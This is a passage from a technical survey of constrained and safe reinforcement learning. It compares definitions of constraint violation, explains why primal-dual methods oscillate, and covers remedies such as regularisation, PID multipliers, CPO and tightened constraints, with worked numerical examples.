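Suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and the limit on expected cost is 0.01 per episode. A policy that crashes once in 100 episodes on average is exactly at the limit. Over 1,000 training episodes, it would crash ten times on average, with zero signed violation and zero hard violation. A per-step limit of zero, by contrast, rules this policy out.

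Discounting widens the gap. At $\gamma=0.99$, a crash at step 500 counts for $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.0066, so a policy that is certain to crash at that step still satisfies a limit of 0.01 on discounted cost. So does any policy whose only crash comes at step 459 or later, which is about 46 seconds into the journey for a vehicle that makes ten decisions a second. Using fixed-length episodes without discounting avoids this problem.

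Harm can also be offset within a single run if costs can be negative. Bai and colleagues allow the cost of a step to range from −1 to 1, so ten safe steps with a cost of −0.1 each would offset one dangerous step with a cost of 1.

In *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Instantaneously Constrained Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Li, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues give a small deterministic example in which the state of a linear system must stay at or below zero. The best controller under the cumulative version of this constraint keeps the *sum* of the states below zero, but the state itself rises above zero at time step 2. They fix this by clipping the constraint function so that safe states count as zero and cannot offset unsafe ones.

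Zero violation "at every time step" does not guarantee safety in each run either. Li and colleagues limit the *expected* cost at each step. If a crash costs 1 and the limit is 0.001 per step, a crash probability of 0.001 at every step satisfies the constraint. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) measures safety by the total of step-wise violations, and a bound on that total does not forbid a violation at any particular step.

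### When the limit is zero

An expected-cost limit gives the same protection as a per-step limit in one case, when no cost is negative and the limit is zero. The average can then meet the limit only if the cost is zero with probability one. Discounting doesn't change this, because every step still has positive weight. *SB-TRPO* (2025) and *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both use this form.

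*SB-TRPO* argues against a positive limit when the aim is never to enter an unsafe state, because such a limit permits some violations and sets an arbitrary level of acceptable risk. In practice, designers also have to adjust the limit from task to task so that learning can progress, which confuses the definition of safety with a setting of the algorithm.

The second point is good, but the first is weaker for hazards with an agreed tolerable failure rate, such as those in IEC 61508. A zero limit can also be impossible to meet. If a pedestrian may step into the road too late for any car to stop, every policy that drives has a positive expected cost.

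When the limit is zero, there is also no policy with an expected cost strictly below it, so Slater's condition fails and the usual bound on the optimal multiplier is unavailable. The usual primal-dual theory therefore does not cover the case in which expected cost best matches the harm.

### Chance constraints and tail risk

Some constraints fall between a limit on expected cost and a requirement on every run. A *chance constraint* limits the probability of a bad run. With $S_{\text{unsafe}}$ for the set of unsafe states, one form is

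$$\Pr\big(s_t\in S_{\text{unsafe}}\ \text{ for some } t\big)\le\delta.$$

Another form, which *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, limits the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a threshold.

Wachi and colleagues show that a limit on expected cost can guarantee the first form, the chance constraint. The probability of entering an unsafe state at some point is at most the sum of the probabilities of being in one at each step, which equals the expected number of unsafe steps. Limiting this expected number to $\delta$, without discounting, therefore guarantees the chance constraint. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that, with a suitable cost, a cumulative constraint implies a probabilistic one but is not equivalent to it. Suppose a policy becomes unsafe in only 0.5% of runs, but then stays unsafe for 100 steps. It satisfies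 a chance constraint of 1%, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, fifty times the limit of 0.01. Replacing the chance constraint with a limit on expected cost can therefore exclude acceptable policies.

A chance constraint takes no account of how bad the bad runs are. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, does, because it is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. If $C$ is the total cost of a run, then

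$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

At $\alpha=1$, CVaR is the expected cost, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero it approaches the worst-case cost. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a general formulation that covers percentile-risk constraints, which include CVaR constraints.

With policies A and B, an expected-cost limit of 10 allows the controller to run A half the time, for a reward of 5. If the limit applies instead to the average cost of the worst 10% of runs (a CVaR constraint), the controller can run A at most 5% of the time, and its reward falls to 0.5. A chance constraint that allows the cost to exceed 10 in at most 5% of runs gives the same result. But if A had a cost of 2,000, the chance constraint would still allow it in 5% of runs, while the CVaR constraint would allow it in only 0.05%.

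A constraint can also require the total cost of an episode to stay within a limit with probability one. *Saute RL* (2022) describes this as much stronger than limits on the average or on CVaR. An experiment in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates the difference. At each step the agent can go left, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or go right and stop. If total damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times. If only the expected damage must stay within 5, the best policy used in the experiment goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Both policies earn an average reward of 5, but a short calculation shows that the second exceeds 5 units of damage in about a third of episodes and reaches 20 or more in about one in 38.

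The safer policy loses no reward here, but it has to track the damage so far. In the general rule from Wachi and colleagues, the agent starts with a budget equal to the limit $\xi$ and, after each step, subtracts the cost and divides the result by the discount factor. The total stays within its limit exactly when no step's cost exceeds the remaining budget, so a limit on the total becomes a per-step limit that changes over time.

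### Which definitions imply which

If costs are nonnegative and no step of any run can have a positive cost, every policy the learner uses has an expected cost of zero and so meets any limit. When every policy meets the limit, both hard and signed violation are zero. Zero signed violation in turn means that the mixture of the training policies meets the limit. None of this applies to a delivered policy that the learner neither used in training nor built as such a mixture.

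A guarantee about individual runs may not keep expected cost within its limit if the per-step limit is positive or the guarantee can fail. A per-step limit of 1 allows a total cost of 100 over 100 steps, ten times the limit for A and B. If a run breaches its limit with probability $\delta$ and all other runs have zero cost, the expected cost can be as high as $\delta$ times the largest possible cost of a run. With $\delta=0.01$, this is 0.01 if the worst outcome is a single crash with a cost of 1, but 10 if a run can accumulate a cost of 1,000.

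| Definition | What it still permits | When it applies | Works that use or analyse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of the delivered policy within the limit, averaged over training runs | Some training runs that deliver an unsafe policy | After training | Bai and colleagues |
| Average expected cost of all policies tried within the limit | Unsafe policies, if safer ones offset them | After training, if the learner delivers the mixture | Müller and colleagues |
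| Zero signed violation | Endless alternation between unsafe and overcautious policies | During training, in total | Efroni and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues |
| Zero hard violation | Costly runs under a policy whose average is within the limit | During training, in every episode | Efroni and colleagues; *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* |
| Every deployed policy within the limit, with probability at least $1-\delta$ | The same costly runs, and unsafe policies in a fraction $\delta$ of training runs | During training, sometimes only after an initial phase | Liu and colleagues; *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* |
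| Chance constraint | A stated fraction of bad runs, however severe | Whenever the policy is in use | Wachi and colleagues; *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* |
| CVaR constraint | Individual runs above the limit, if the average of the worst fraction is within it | Whenever the policy is in use | *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* |
| No breach at any time step, with probability one or $1-\delta$ | No breach, or breaches with probability at most $\delta$ | During training, after it, or both, depending on the theorem | *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*; *SB-TRPO*, through a zero limit |

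## Why ordinary primal-dual learning breaks its constraints

A primal-dual method has to find the right Lagrange multiplier while it is still learning how to act. It does this by repeating a short loop. The learner estimates the expected cost of its current policy, raises the multiplier if that cost exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise, and then improves the policy for the adjusted reward $r-\lambda c$. With step size $\eta$, the multiplier changes by

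$$\lambda_{k+1}=\big[\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_c(\pi_k)-d)\big]_+,$$

where the bracket stops the price from going negative. Because the policy step is an ordinary learning problem, the loop scales to large problems.

### The loop on two policies

In the earlier example, policy A has reward 10 and cost 20, policy B has no reward and no cost, and the limit is 10. The multiplier starts at 0, the step size is 0.01, and the learner knows both policies exactly and runs whichever scores higher at the current multiplier. It starts with A, whose cost is 10 over the limit, so the multiplier rises by 0.1 per episode and reaches 0.5 after five episodes. At 0.5 the two policies tie. If the learner picks B whenever they tie, the multiplier falls to 0.4, the learner runs A again, and the multiplier returns to 0.5, so A and B alternate forever.

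Over 1,000 episodes, the learner runs A 502 times and B 498 times. Its average cost is 10.04, very close to the limit, but its hard violation is 5,020, compared with a signed violation of 40.

The share of unsafe episodes depends on the limit. With a limit of 15, A raises the multiplier by 0.05 and B lowers it by 0.15, so the learner settles into running A three times for every B. The long-run average cost is 15, as intended, but three quarters of the episodes breach the limit. A smaller step size lengthens the opening run of unsafe episodes but doesn't change these proportions. With a step size of 0.001 and a limit of 10, the learner starts with 50 episodes of A instead of five.

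The multiplier and the signed violation add up the same excesses, so the signed violation can never exceed the current multiplier divided by the step size. In the example, this limit is at most 0.5/0.01, or 50. The multiplier does not limit hard violation in this way, which keeps growing while the multiplier moves between 0.4 and 0.5.

### A price that rises too late

The five unsafe episodes at the start happen because the multiplier rises only after the cost has exceeded the limit. Starting the multiplier high can prevent such violations, but it can also reduce reward. When Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) started it at 1,000 for simulated point robots in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, the robots stayed within the limit but lost a lot of reward. In the two-policy example, the same starting value would lead to almost 10,000 episodes of B before the first episode of A.

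A high starting value also stops helping once the multiplier has come down, and a policy can then start violating its constraint because it has become better at the task. In another of their tasks, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe region. Under primal-dual learning, it roughly kept to the limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run. Its constraint cost then spiked because running required a higher multiplier, and the updates didn't raise it quickly enough.

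### Estimates that lean towards risk

Unlike the two-policy learner, which knew the true costs, a real learner has to estimate them from episodes it has already run. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization*, point out that without prior information about the constraint, no algorithm can ensure that every policy it chooses satisfies the constraint, because it sees the relevant data only after choosing. They therefore allow violations in individual episodes and try to keep the total small.

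The algorithms in this theory also deliberately underestimate costs. Efroni and colleagues subtract an allowance from each estimated cost, which shrinks roughly with the inverse square root of the number of times the learner has tried the action. With high probability, this ensures that the best permitted policy always looks permitted, so the learner doesn't discard it after a few unlucky samples. But the same allowance can make an unsafe policy look permitted. If it adds up to 4 over an episode, a policy with an estimated cost of 13 counts as 9 and passes a limit of 10. The learner then runs the policy to get a better estimate of its cost.

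### Why the policy keeps swinging

Even with better estimates, policies A and B would keep alternating and only the average over episodes would converge, because no value of the Lagrange multiplier makes the half-and-half mixture score higher than both of them.

One might blame the abrupt jump from A to B, since practical methods change the policy gradually. The standard update multiplies the probability of each action by an exponential of its current score:

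$$\pi_{k+1}(a\,|\,s)\;\propto\;\pi_k(a\,|\,s)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,Q_k(s,a)\big),$$

where $Q_k(s,a)$ is the expected total of $r-\lambda_k c$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Apply this to a coin that picks A with probability $p$, starting from $p=1/2$ and a multiplier of 0, again with a step size of 0.01. A scores higher while the price is below 0.5, so $p$ rises. By the time the price reaches 0.5, $p$ is about 0.73 and the expected cost is well over the limit, so the price keeps climbing until $p$ has fallen back to one half. Then $p$ overshoots in the other direction. The expected cost swings between about 5 and 15 roughly once every 65 episodes and never settles, like a pendulum without friction.

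Müller and colleagues simulated a small random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. Doubling the learning rate of the unmodified primal-dual method halved the time each oscillation took but barely changed its size, and no choice of learning rate damped the oscillations. The researchers had to design the problem so that reward and safety conflicted, because in a purely random problem the constraint is usually easy to satisfy and nothing oscillates. That choice is fair, since a safety constraint matters most when it conflicts with performance.

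The learner can still return the mixture policy. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that this requires storing every intermediate policy, and that any single policy picked from the mixture may far exceed the limit. In practice, people deploy the last policy instead.

### The square-root bounds

Early work proved that regret (the reward lost during learning) and constraint violation both grow at most like $\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes. Efroni and colleagues showed this for problems small enough to list every state. Ding, Wei and colleagues extended it to problems with any number of states, provided the designer supplies $d$ numerical features that describe the transitions. Their bound on both quantities is of order $dH^{2.5}\sqrt T$, where $H$ is the length of an episode and $T=HK$ is the total number of steps. For the primal-dual algorithms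 in both papers, the violation bounds apply to signed violation.

Part of the square root comes from estimation error. After $k$ episodes this error is typically of order $1/\sqrt k$, and over $K$ episodes the errors add up to about $2\sqrt K$.

The rest comes from the step size. *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues, 2024) bounds the gap between the dual function's value at the best multiplier found so far and its optimal value. If the multiplier starts at 0, one term in the bound, $\lambda^{*2}/(2\eta K)$, shrinks as the step size $\eta$ grows, while another grows in proportion to $\eta$. The two balance when $\eta$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt K$, and Efroni and colleagues use a step of this size. The signed violation can be as large as the multiplier divided by $\eta$, so it can grow like $\sqrt K$. In the two-policy example, a step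 of 0.01 for 10,000 episodes allows a signed violation of 50. For a million episodes, the rule gives a step of 0.001, which allows a signed violation of 500.

Efroni and colleagues also analysed algorithms that solve the linear program afresh in every episode, and proved the square-root bound on hard violation for them. A linear program returns the right mixture directly, so nothing oscillates, but solving it takes a lot of computation. Their first version has on the order of $S^2AH$ unknowns for $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, which is a billion for 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps. A smaller version has about a million. Oscillation therefore comes from using a method that scales, not from the constrained problem itself. Efroni and colleagues left open whether a primal-dual method could match the stronger bound.

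### Making the last policy converge

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed two repairs in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*. The first, regularisation, gives the policy a small bonus for randomness and pulls the multiplier gently towards zero, both with weight $\tau$. Together these damp the swings, like friction on the pendulum. In the coin example with $\tau=0.1$, the swings eventually shrink tenfold about every 2,300 episodes.

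The friction also changes the policy the method converges to. With $\tau=0.1$, the coin settles at an expected cost of about 10.05 instead of 10. With $\tau=1$, the swings shrink ten times as fast, but the final cost is about 10.5. The final policy is therefore slightly unsafe, and a smaller $\tau$ brings it closer to the limit but slows convergence. Ding and Zhang's team note that a more conservative constraint can offset the remaining excess, so that the last policy has no violation.

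Their other fix is the optimistic gradient method, in which each update uses a prediction of the next gradient based on the previous one. ("Optimistic" here is unrelated to the allowance for uncertain costs.) The prediction damps the swings without changing the problem, so the updates still settle at the correct solution. The error shrinks by a constant factor per update, but Lu and colleagues warn that the factor depends on quantities that may be unbounded.

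Müller and colleagues extended regularisation to problems with several constraints and an unknown environment, where the learner estimates everything from its own episodes. They proved the first bound on hard violation for an efficient primal-dual algorithm, of order $K^{0.93}$. The bound shows that the average hard violation per episode tends to zero, which no bound on signed violation can show. At this rate, however, halving the average takes more than 10,000 times as many episodes. The bound also implies that at most about $K^{0.93}/\epsilon$ episodes exceed the limit by $\epsilon$ or more. For $\epsilon=0.1$, that number is larger than $K$ until $K$ reaches roughly $10^{14}$, even if all the constants are 1.

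The algorithm behaved much better than this in their simulations, where its oscillations died down while the unmodified method kept violating the constraint. However, they chose the settings for those runs by trial and error, because the theorem's settings would have needed many more episodes to show a benefit. The good results therefore came from different settings than the ones used in the proof.

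Lu and colleagues start from *dual descent*, which finds a nearly optimal policy for the current Lagrange multiplier (the weight on constraint violations) before changing the multiplier. Dual descent is stable but slow, because each change requires solving a whole learning problem. They show that one policy update per change is enough if the learner first solves the problem accurately at the starting multiplier. The table, based on their comparison, shows how many policy updates each method needs before its last policy is within $\epsilon$ of both the best permitted reward and the constraint limit. The third column ignores constants.

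| Method | Updates needed | At $\epsilon=0.1$ | Constraints | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues (2023), regularised | $\epsilon^{-6}$ | 1,000,000 | One | Episodes can start in every state |
| Ding and colleagues (2023), optimistic | $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ | Depends on the problem | One | Episodes can start in every state; possibly unbounded constants |
| Müller and colleagues | $\epsilon^{-10}$ | 10,000,000,000 | Several | Episodes of fixed length |
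| Lu and colleagues, one policy update per price change | $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ | About 3,200 | Several | Accurate solution at the first price |
| Lu and colleagues, dual descent | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | 100 | Several | Accurate solution at every price |

The condition on starting states is demanding. For a vehicle, it would mean starting some training episodes an instant before a collision. Lu and colleagues remove this condition, which may matter more in practice than the better exponent. They also list a 2026 result by Mondal and Aggarwal that needs $\epsilon^{-4}$ updates for a single constraint. That result covers more general families of policies, but it requires a technical condition that a common family fails to meet.

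Convergence of the last policy clearly improves the finished controller but does little for safety during training, because the Lagrange multiplier still rises late and the learner still oscillates before settling on that policy. The rate in the table for Müller and colleagues also assumes exact knowledge of each policy's expected reward and cost, so it does not account for having to estimate them.

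### Learning the features as well

Ding, Wei and colleagues assumed that the designer supplies the features, whereas Zhou and colleagues study *low-rank* problems, in which the learner has to discover them. In these problems, each transition probability is the inner product of two $d$-dimensional vectors, one describing the current state and action and the other describing the next state. The learner fits both vectors to data.

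To collect good data, the learner takes exploratory actions with probability $k^{-p}$ in round $k$. The signed violation of the policies that the algorithm computes is at most of order $K^{1/2+p}$. For the policies that the algorithm executes, exploration adds a term of order $K^{1-p}$. Setting $p=0$ gives the familiar $\sqrt K$ bound for the computed policies, but the learner then explores with random actions in every round. For the executed policies, $p=1/4$ gives the best bound, which is of order $K^{3/4}$. After 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the $\sqrt K$ bound is 100 and the $K^{3/4}$ bound is 1,000.

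A second algorithm in the same paper controls hard violation. It permits a policy only if the estimated cost plus a margin for error stays within the limit, whereas Efroni and colleagues subtracted a margin. This keeps the hard violation of the computed policies at order $\sqrt K$, but the regret bound worsens from $K^{1/2}$ to $K^{3/4}$.

Neither bound covers all of training. The learner must reach a suitable state before it can explore from there, and the totals leave out the costs incurred on the way. Those steps are harmless in a simulator, but a vehicle learning on a public road would have to drive them. Zhou and colleagues state that their guarantees do not imply safety in each training episode.

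### Neural networks and controlled multipliers

Deep reinforcement learning uses the same loop with a neural network as the policy. PPO-Lagrangian, for example, adds a multiplier to proximal policy optimisation, a popular algorithm that keeps each policy change small. Chen and colleagues tested it in Bullet-Safety-Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks, with a cost limit of 10. On one simulated car task, they ran training five times at each of eight constant policy learning rates. The average cost ranged from 1.3 to 15.2 and exceeded the limit at three of the rates. It did not rise or fall steadily with the learning rate, so a designer could not have predicted which rates would be safe. At the baseline rate, the cost was 12.5 with a spread of 11 across runs.

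These runs already included a common remedy for oscillation, the *PID multiplier*. PID (proportional, integral, derivative) control is a standard engineering method for holding a quantity such as temperature at a target. Here it sets the multiplier to

$$\lambda_k=\big[K_P\,(J_c^k-d)+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,(J_c^k-J_c^{k-1})\big]_+,$$

where $J_c^k$ is the measured cost at update $k$, $I_k$ is the accumulated excess (never below zero), and $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ are fixed weights. With $K_P=K_D=0$ this is the ordinary loop. The proportional term reacts to the current excess at once, and the derivative term reacts to a rising cost before it reaches the limit.

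In the coin example, adding a proportional term with $K_P=0.01$ shrinks the swings tenfold in roughly 500 episodes, and the cost settles at exactly 10. Both results are better than with regularisation. But the controller still acts on measured costs, so it can't prevent the first violation, and measurement noise directly affects the multiplier.

Chen and colleagues added a further change, which adapts the policy's learning rate to the multiplier. A higher price makes the adjusted reward steeper, so the same step moves the policy further. With the multiplier fixed at 1, a learning rate of 0.0006 beat 0.0003, and at 5 the order reversed. Their two adaptive rules lower the learning rate as the multiplier rises, one in inverse proportion and the other in inverse proportion to the square. Across eight settings each, these rules gave the following results on the car task:

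| Learning rate | Average reward | Average cost (limit 10) | Settings above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 514 | 9.0 | 3 of 8 |
| Inverse | 529 | 11.0 | 4 of 8 |
| Inverse square | 531 | 9.9 | 3 of 8 |

The adaptive rules earned more reward and made performance less sensitive to tuning, but they did not reduce violations. The theorem on constraints guarantees only that the long-run average cost stays within the limit, and the analysis of the learning rates assumes a convexity property that, according to the paper, reinforcement learning problems generally lack. The scores come from simple simulated robots in 2024, so they are outdated as a measure of performance, but they illustrate that damping the multiplier does not by itself enforce the limit.

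*Constrained Policy Optimization*, or CPO, avoids carrying a multiplier from one update to the next. Each time it solves a small optimisation problem: increase the predicted reward as much as possible while the predicted cost stays within the limit and the policy stays close to the old one. This yields a fresh multiplier for every update, so the price no longer has to catch up. The predictions are accurate only near the old policy, however, and Achiam and colleagues bound the resulting error by

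$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\delta$ limits how far the policy may move in one update and $\epsilon_c$ is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from acting once by the new policy instead of the old. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\epsilon_c=1$, the permitted excess is about 1,400. If no step can cost more than 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100 under any policy, so at these values the bound rules out nothing.

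In the 2017 experiments, CPO's constraint violations were far smaller than its bound allowed. It held the cost almost exactly at the limit for the point robots and close to it for the more complex ones, while the primal-dual baseline often corrected too much or too little. Fixed penalties did worst of all on the four-legged robot's running task. A weight of 1 led to very high costs, and with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward, much like policies A and B on either side of the penalty weight where the preferred policy switches.

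CPO still slightly exceeded its cost limit because of its approximations. To compensate, Achiam and colleagues added a second cost to the constraint, the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon. Holding this larger total to the same limit removed almost all of the remaining excess in the true cost.

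## Primal-dual methods that tighten the constraint

When Achiam and colleagues added a second cost to their constraint, the learner aimed below the real limit, so its errors mostly left the original cost within that limit. A designer can get the same effect more directly by giving the learner a limit of $d-\kappa$ instead of $d$. If training leaves the expected cost no more than $\kappa$ above this tightened limit, it is still within the real one. The zero-violation theorems discussed here depend on choosing $\kappa$ large enough to cover learning errors but small enough to reduce the reward only slightly.

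### Policies A and B with a lower limit

For policies A and B, lowering the limit from 10 to 9 ($\kappa=1$) changes the best mixture from 50% A to 45% A. The expected cost falls from 10 to 9 and the expected reward from 5 to 4.5. The learner can now exceed the lowered limit by up to one unit of expected cost and still meet the real one. For example, if it runs A half the time by mistake, its expected cost is 10, exactly the real limit.

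Tightening the constraint works for an average, but it doesn't make individual episodes safe. One example is the primal-dual learner that runs whichever policy scores higher at the current multiplier. With a limit of 9 and the same step size of 0.01, the multiplier rises by 0.11 after each episode of A and falls by 0.09 after each episode of B. Over 1,000 episodes, the learner runs A 453 times instead of 502. The average cost is 9.06, so the signed violation of the real limit is zero. But each episode of A still exceeds the real limit by 10, so the hard violation is 4,530, only a little below the earlier 5,020.

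A tighter limit makes breaches rarer but doesn't prevent them all. With a limit of 1, the learner still runs A in one episode out of 20. With a limit of 0, it stops running A after three episodes and earns no reward after that.

The margin needed to remove signed violation is surprisingly small. As before, the multiplier adds up the excesses, this time over the tightened limit. If it starts at zero and ends at $\lambda_K$ after $K$ episodes, then

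$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_K}{\eta}-\kappa K.$$

The first term on the right is the violation that accumulates while the multiplier is too low. The second is the amount the margin offsets, which is $\kappa$ per episode. With $\kappa=1$, the accumulated violation in the example is at most 60, so 60 episodes are enough to offset it. Over 10,000 episodes, a margin of only about 0.006 is enough, and it lowers the reward by 0.003 per episode. For a million episodes and a step size of 0.001, the required margin falls to about 0.0005. If the step size shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$, the accumulated violation grows like $\sqrt K$, while the offset grows in proportion to $K$.

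Tightening the constraint also removes the small excess cost that regularisation left in the coin example. Lowering the limit by 0.05 brings the final expected cost back to 10.

### An idea from convex optimisation

Bai and colleagues took the tightened constraint from *Conservative Stochastic Optimization with Expectation Constraints* (Akhtar, Bedi and Rajawat, 2020). In that paper, a learner chooses a list of numbers, such as the weights of a classifier, to minimise an average loss while keeping the average of another quantity at or below zero. The learner sees one random data point at a time. All the functions are convex, and the problem has no states or actions.

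Akhtar and colleagues tighten the constraint by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of data points. They prove that the average loss is within order $1/\sqrt T$ of the optimum, and that the expected signed violation, meaning the constraint function summed over all $T$ steps, is at most zero.

They credit the underlying trick to earlier work, which forced the average violation to zero when the constraint functions are known rather than random. In that work, the gap to the best loss shrank only like $T^{-1/4}$, which is 0.1 after 10,000 steps, compared with 0.01 at the rate of $1/\sqrt T$. Their new result was that a learner could remove the violation and keep the faster rate, even with random constraints.

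By convexity, the average of all the lists of numbers is itself a candidate solution, and its constraint value is no higher than the average of theirs. This holds for occupancy measures but not for policies, as the two-step task illustrated.

### The conservative stochastic primal-dual algorithm

Bai and colleagues therefore work with occupancy measures. Their conservative stochastic primal-dual algorithm (CSPDA) starts from the linear program for constrained MDPs and tightens its cost constraint:

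$$\max_{\nu\ge 0}\;\sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le(1-\gamma)\,d-\kappa$$

and the balance equations. The margin $\kappa$ is on the scaled measure, in which totals are multiplied by $1-\gamma$.

The learner can't solve this program directly, because the balance equations contain the unknown transition probabilities. The algorithm instead puts a price on breaking those equations too. With a multiplier $u$ for the cost and a number $v(s)$ for each state, the Lagrangian is

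$$L(\nu,u,v)=(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu(s)v(s)+u\big[(1-\gamma)d-\kappa\big]+\sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\Big[r(s,a)-u\,c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')-v(s)\Big].$$

At the solution, $v(s)$ is the expected total reward from state $s$ onward, minus the cost weighted by its multiplier. The last bracket then compares an action's immediate and future value with $v(s)$. The solution is a *saddle point*, meaning that changing $\nu$ alone cannot raise $L$ and changing the multipliers alone cannot lower it.

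The transition probabilities appear only in an average over next states, so a single sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate of that term. Each of the $T$ rounds has four steps:

1. Draw a state and action, usually with the probabilities in the current table $\nu$ and otherwise uniformly at random, so that every pair has a chance.
2. Ask the generative model for a reward and a next state, and draw a starting state as well.
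3. Move $u$ and $v$ a small step in the direction that lowers the estimated Lagrangian, and cut them back if they exceed fixed caps.
4. Multiply the sampled pair's entry in $\nu$ by an exponential of its estimated score, then rescale the table so that it adds up to one.

To keep the score estimates in the fourth step unbiased, the algorithm divides by the probability of having drawn the pair. When that probability is tiny, the score could be huge, and the exponential of a huge positive score would make the other entries in the table negligible. Bai and colleagues therefore subtract a constant that makes every score zero or negative. The sampled pair then never gains weight before the rescaling, and a bad pair loses more than a good one. On average, the subtraction affects all pairs equally.

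The cap on $u$ comes from the earlier bound on the optimal multiplier, which is a difference in reward divided by the strict feasibility margin ($\varphi$, on the same scale). Scaled rewards differ by at most 1. If $\kappa$ is at most half of $\varphi$, at least half the margin remains after tightening, so the optimal multiplier is at most $2/\varphi$. The algorithm caps $u$ at twice this value. The user must therefore know $\varphi$, or a positive lower bound on it, before training starts.

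After the last round, the algorithm averages all $T$ tables and converts the result into a policy with the usual formula. The average settles even if the individual tables oscillate. Because the output is a single policy that randomises in each state, it avoids the storage problem of mixture policies, but only when the problem is small enough to list every state-action pair.

### Why the margin covers the error

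The proof first bounds the distance from the saddle point. For $I$ constraints, $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, define

$$e=\frac{C}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{I\,|S|\,|A|\,\log(|S||A|)}{T}},$$

where $C$ is a constant. In expectation, the averaged table exceeds the tightened cost limit by at most $e$, breaks the balance equations by at most $(1-\gamma)e$ in total, and earns at most $e/\varphi$ less than the best solution of the tightened problem.

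Bai and colleagues set the margin to $\kappa=2e$. Half of it covers the table's excess cost, and the other half covers the change in cost when the table is converted to a policy. A table that breaks the balance equations is not the occupancy measure of any policy, so the policy recovered from it has a slightly different cost. An imbalance at one step carries over into later steps, and its discounted total can be up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as large. The cost can therefore change by at most $e$ in expectation. After undoing the scaling, the tightened limit plus the two errors equals $d$, so the expected violation is zero.

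Mixing the best permitted occupancy measure with that of the safest policy gives a bound on the reward lost by tightening the limit. If the safest policy has a weight of $\kappa/\varphi$, the mixture meets the tightened limit. For policies A and B, with $\kappa=1$ and a margin of 10, this means combining 90% of the half-and-half mixture with 10% of B, which gives the 45% share of A found earlier. Since scaled rewards lie between 0 and 1, the mixture loses at most $\kappa/\varphi$ of reward, and the best policy under the tightened limit loses no more than the mixture does.

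With $\kappa=2e$, tightening costs up to $2e/\varphi$ and imperfect learning another $e/\varphi$, so in this bound most of the lost reward pays for the margin. Both losses shrink like $1/\sqrt T$. To get within $\epsilon$ of the best permitted reward, the algorithm needs on the order of

$$\frac{I\,|S|\,|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2\varphi^2\epsilon^2}$$

samples, leaving out the logarithm. Halving $\epsilon$ takes four times as many samples, and so does halving the strict feasibility margin.

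With $\kappa=0$, the same analysis gives an $\epsilon$-feasible policy from the same order of samples. Tightening therefore changes the constant factor but not the rate. This is the method's main attraction, since eliminating small violations might have required a much slower algorithm.

### What the theorem promises

For the delivered policy $\bar\pi$ and the best permitted policy $\pi^*$, the theorem states that

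$$J_r(\pi^*)-\mathbb{E}\big[J_r(\bar\pi)\big]\le\epsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}\big[J_c(\bar\pi)\big]\le d.$$

The second condition is the weakest of the definitions of zero violation, which lets some training runs deliver an unsafe policy.

The proof gives very little help in estimating how often this might happen. Its two sources of error, the table's excess cost and the conversion to a policy, add up to at most $\kappa$ *on average*, and a run delivers an unsafe policy only if its own errors add up to more than $\kappa$. Markov's inequality bounds the probability that a nonnegative quantity reaches a given level by its average divided by that level. Here the average and the level can both equal $\kappa$, so the bound on the probability is 100%.

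A designer could use Markov's inequality to limit the chance of an unsafe policy to 5% by making the margin 20 times the average error. The bound on the reward lost to tightening would then also be 20 times larger, and bringing it back down would take 400 times as many samples. Markov's inequality is crude, and a more careful argument would probably need far fewer samples, but the theorem Bai and colleagues prove does not include one.

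### A test on a queue

Their experiment uses a queue with room for five customers, which gives six states. In each time slot, the controller chooses the probability of completing a service (0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8) and the probability of a new arrival (0.4, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7), so there are 16 combinations. The reward is 5 minus the number of customers waiting.

Two constraints keep the controller from simply serving fast and turning people away. With service probability $a$, arrival probability $b$ and a discount factor of 0.5, the discounted totals of $3-10a$ and of $1.2-8(1-b)^2$ must both be at least zero. The first constraint keeps the discounted average of $a$ at or below 0.3.

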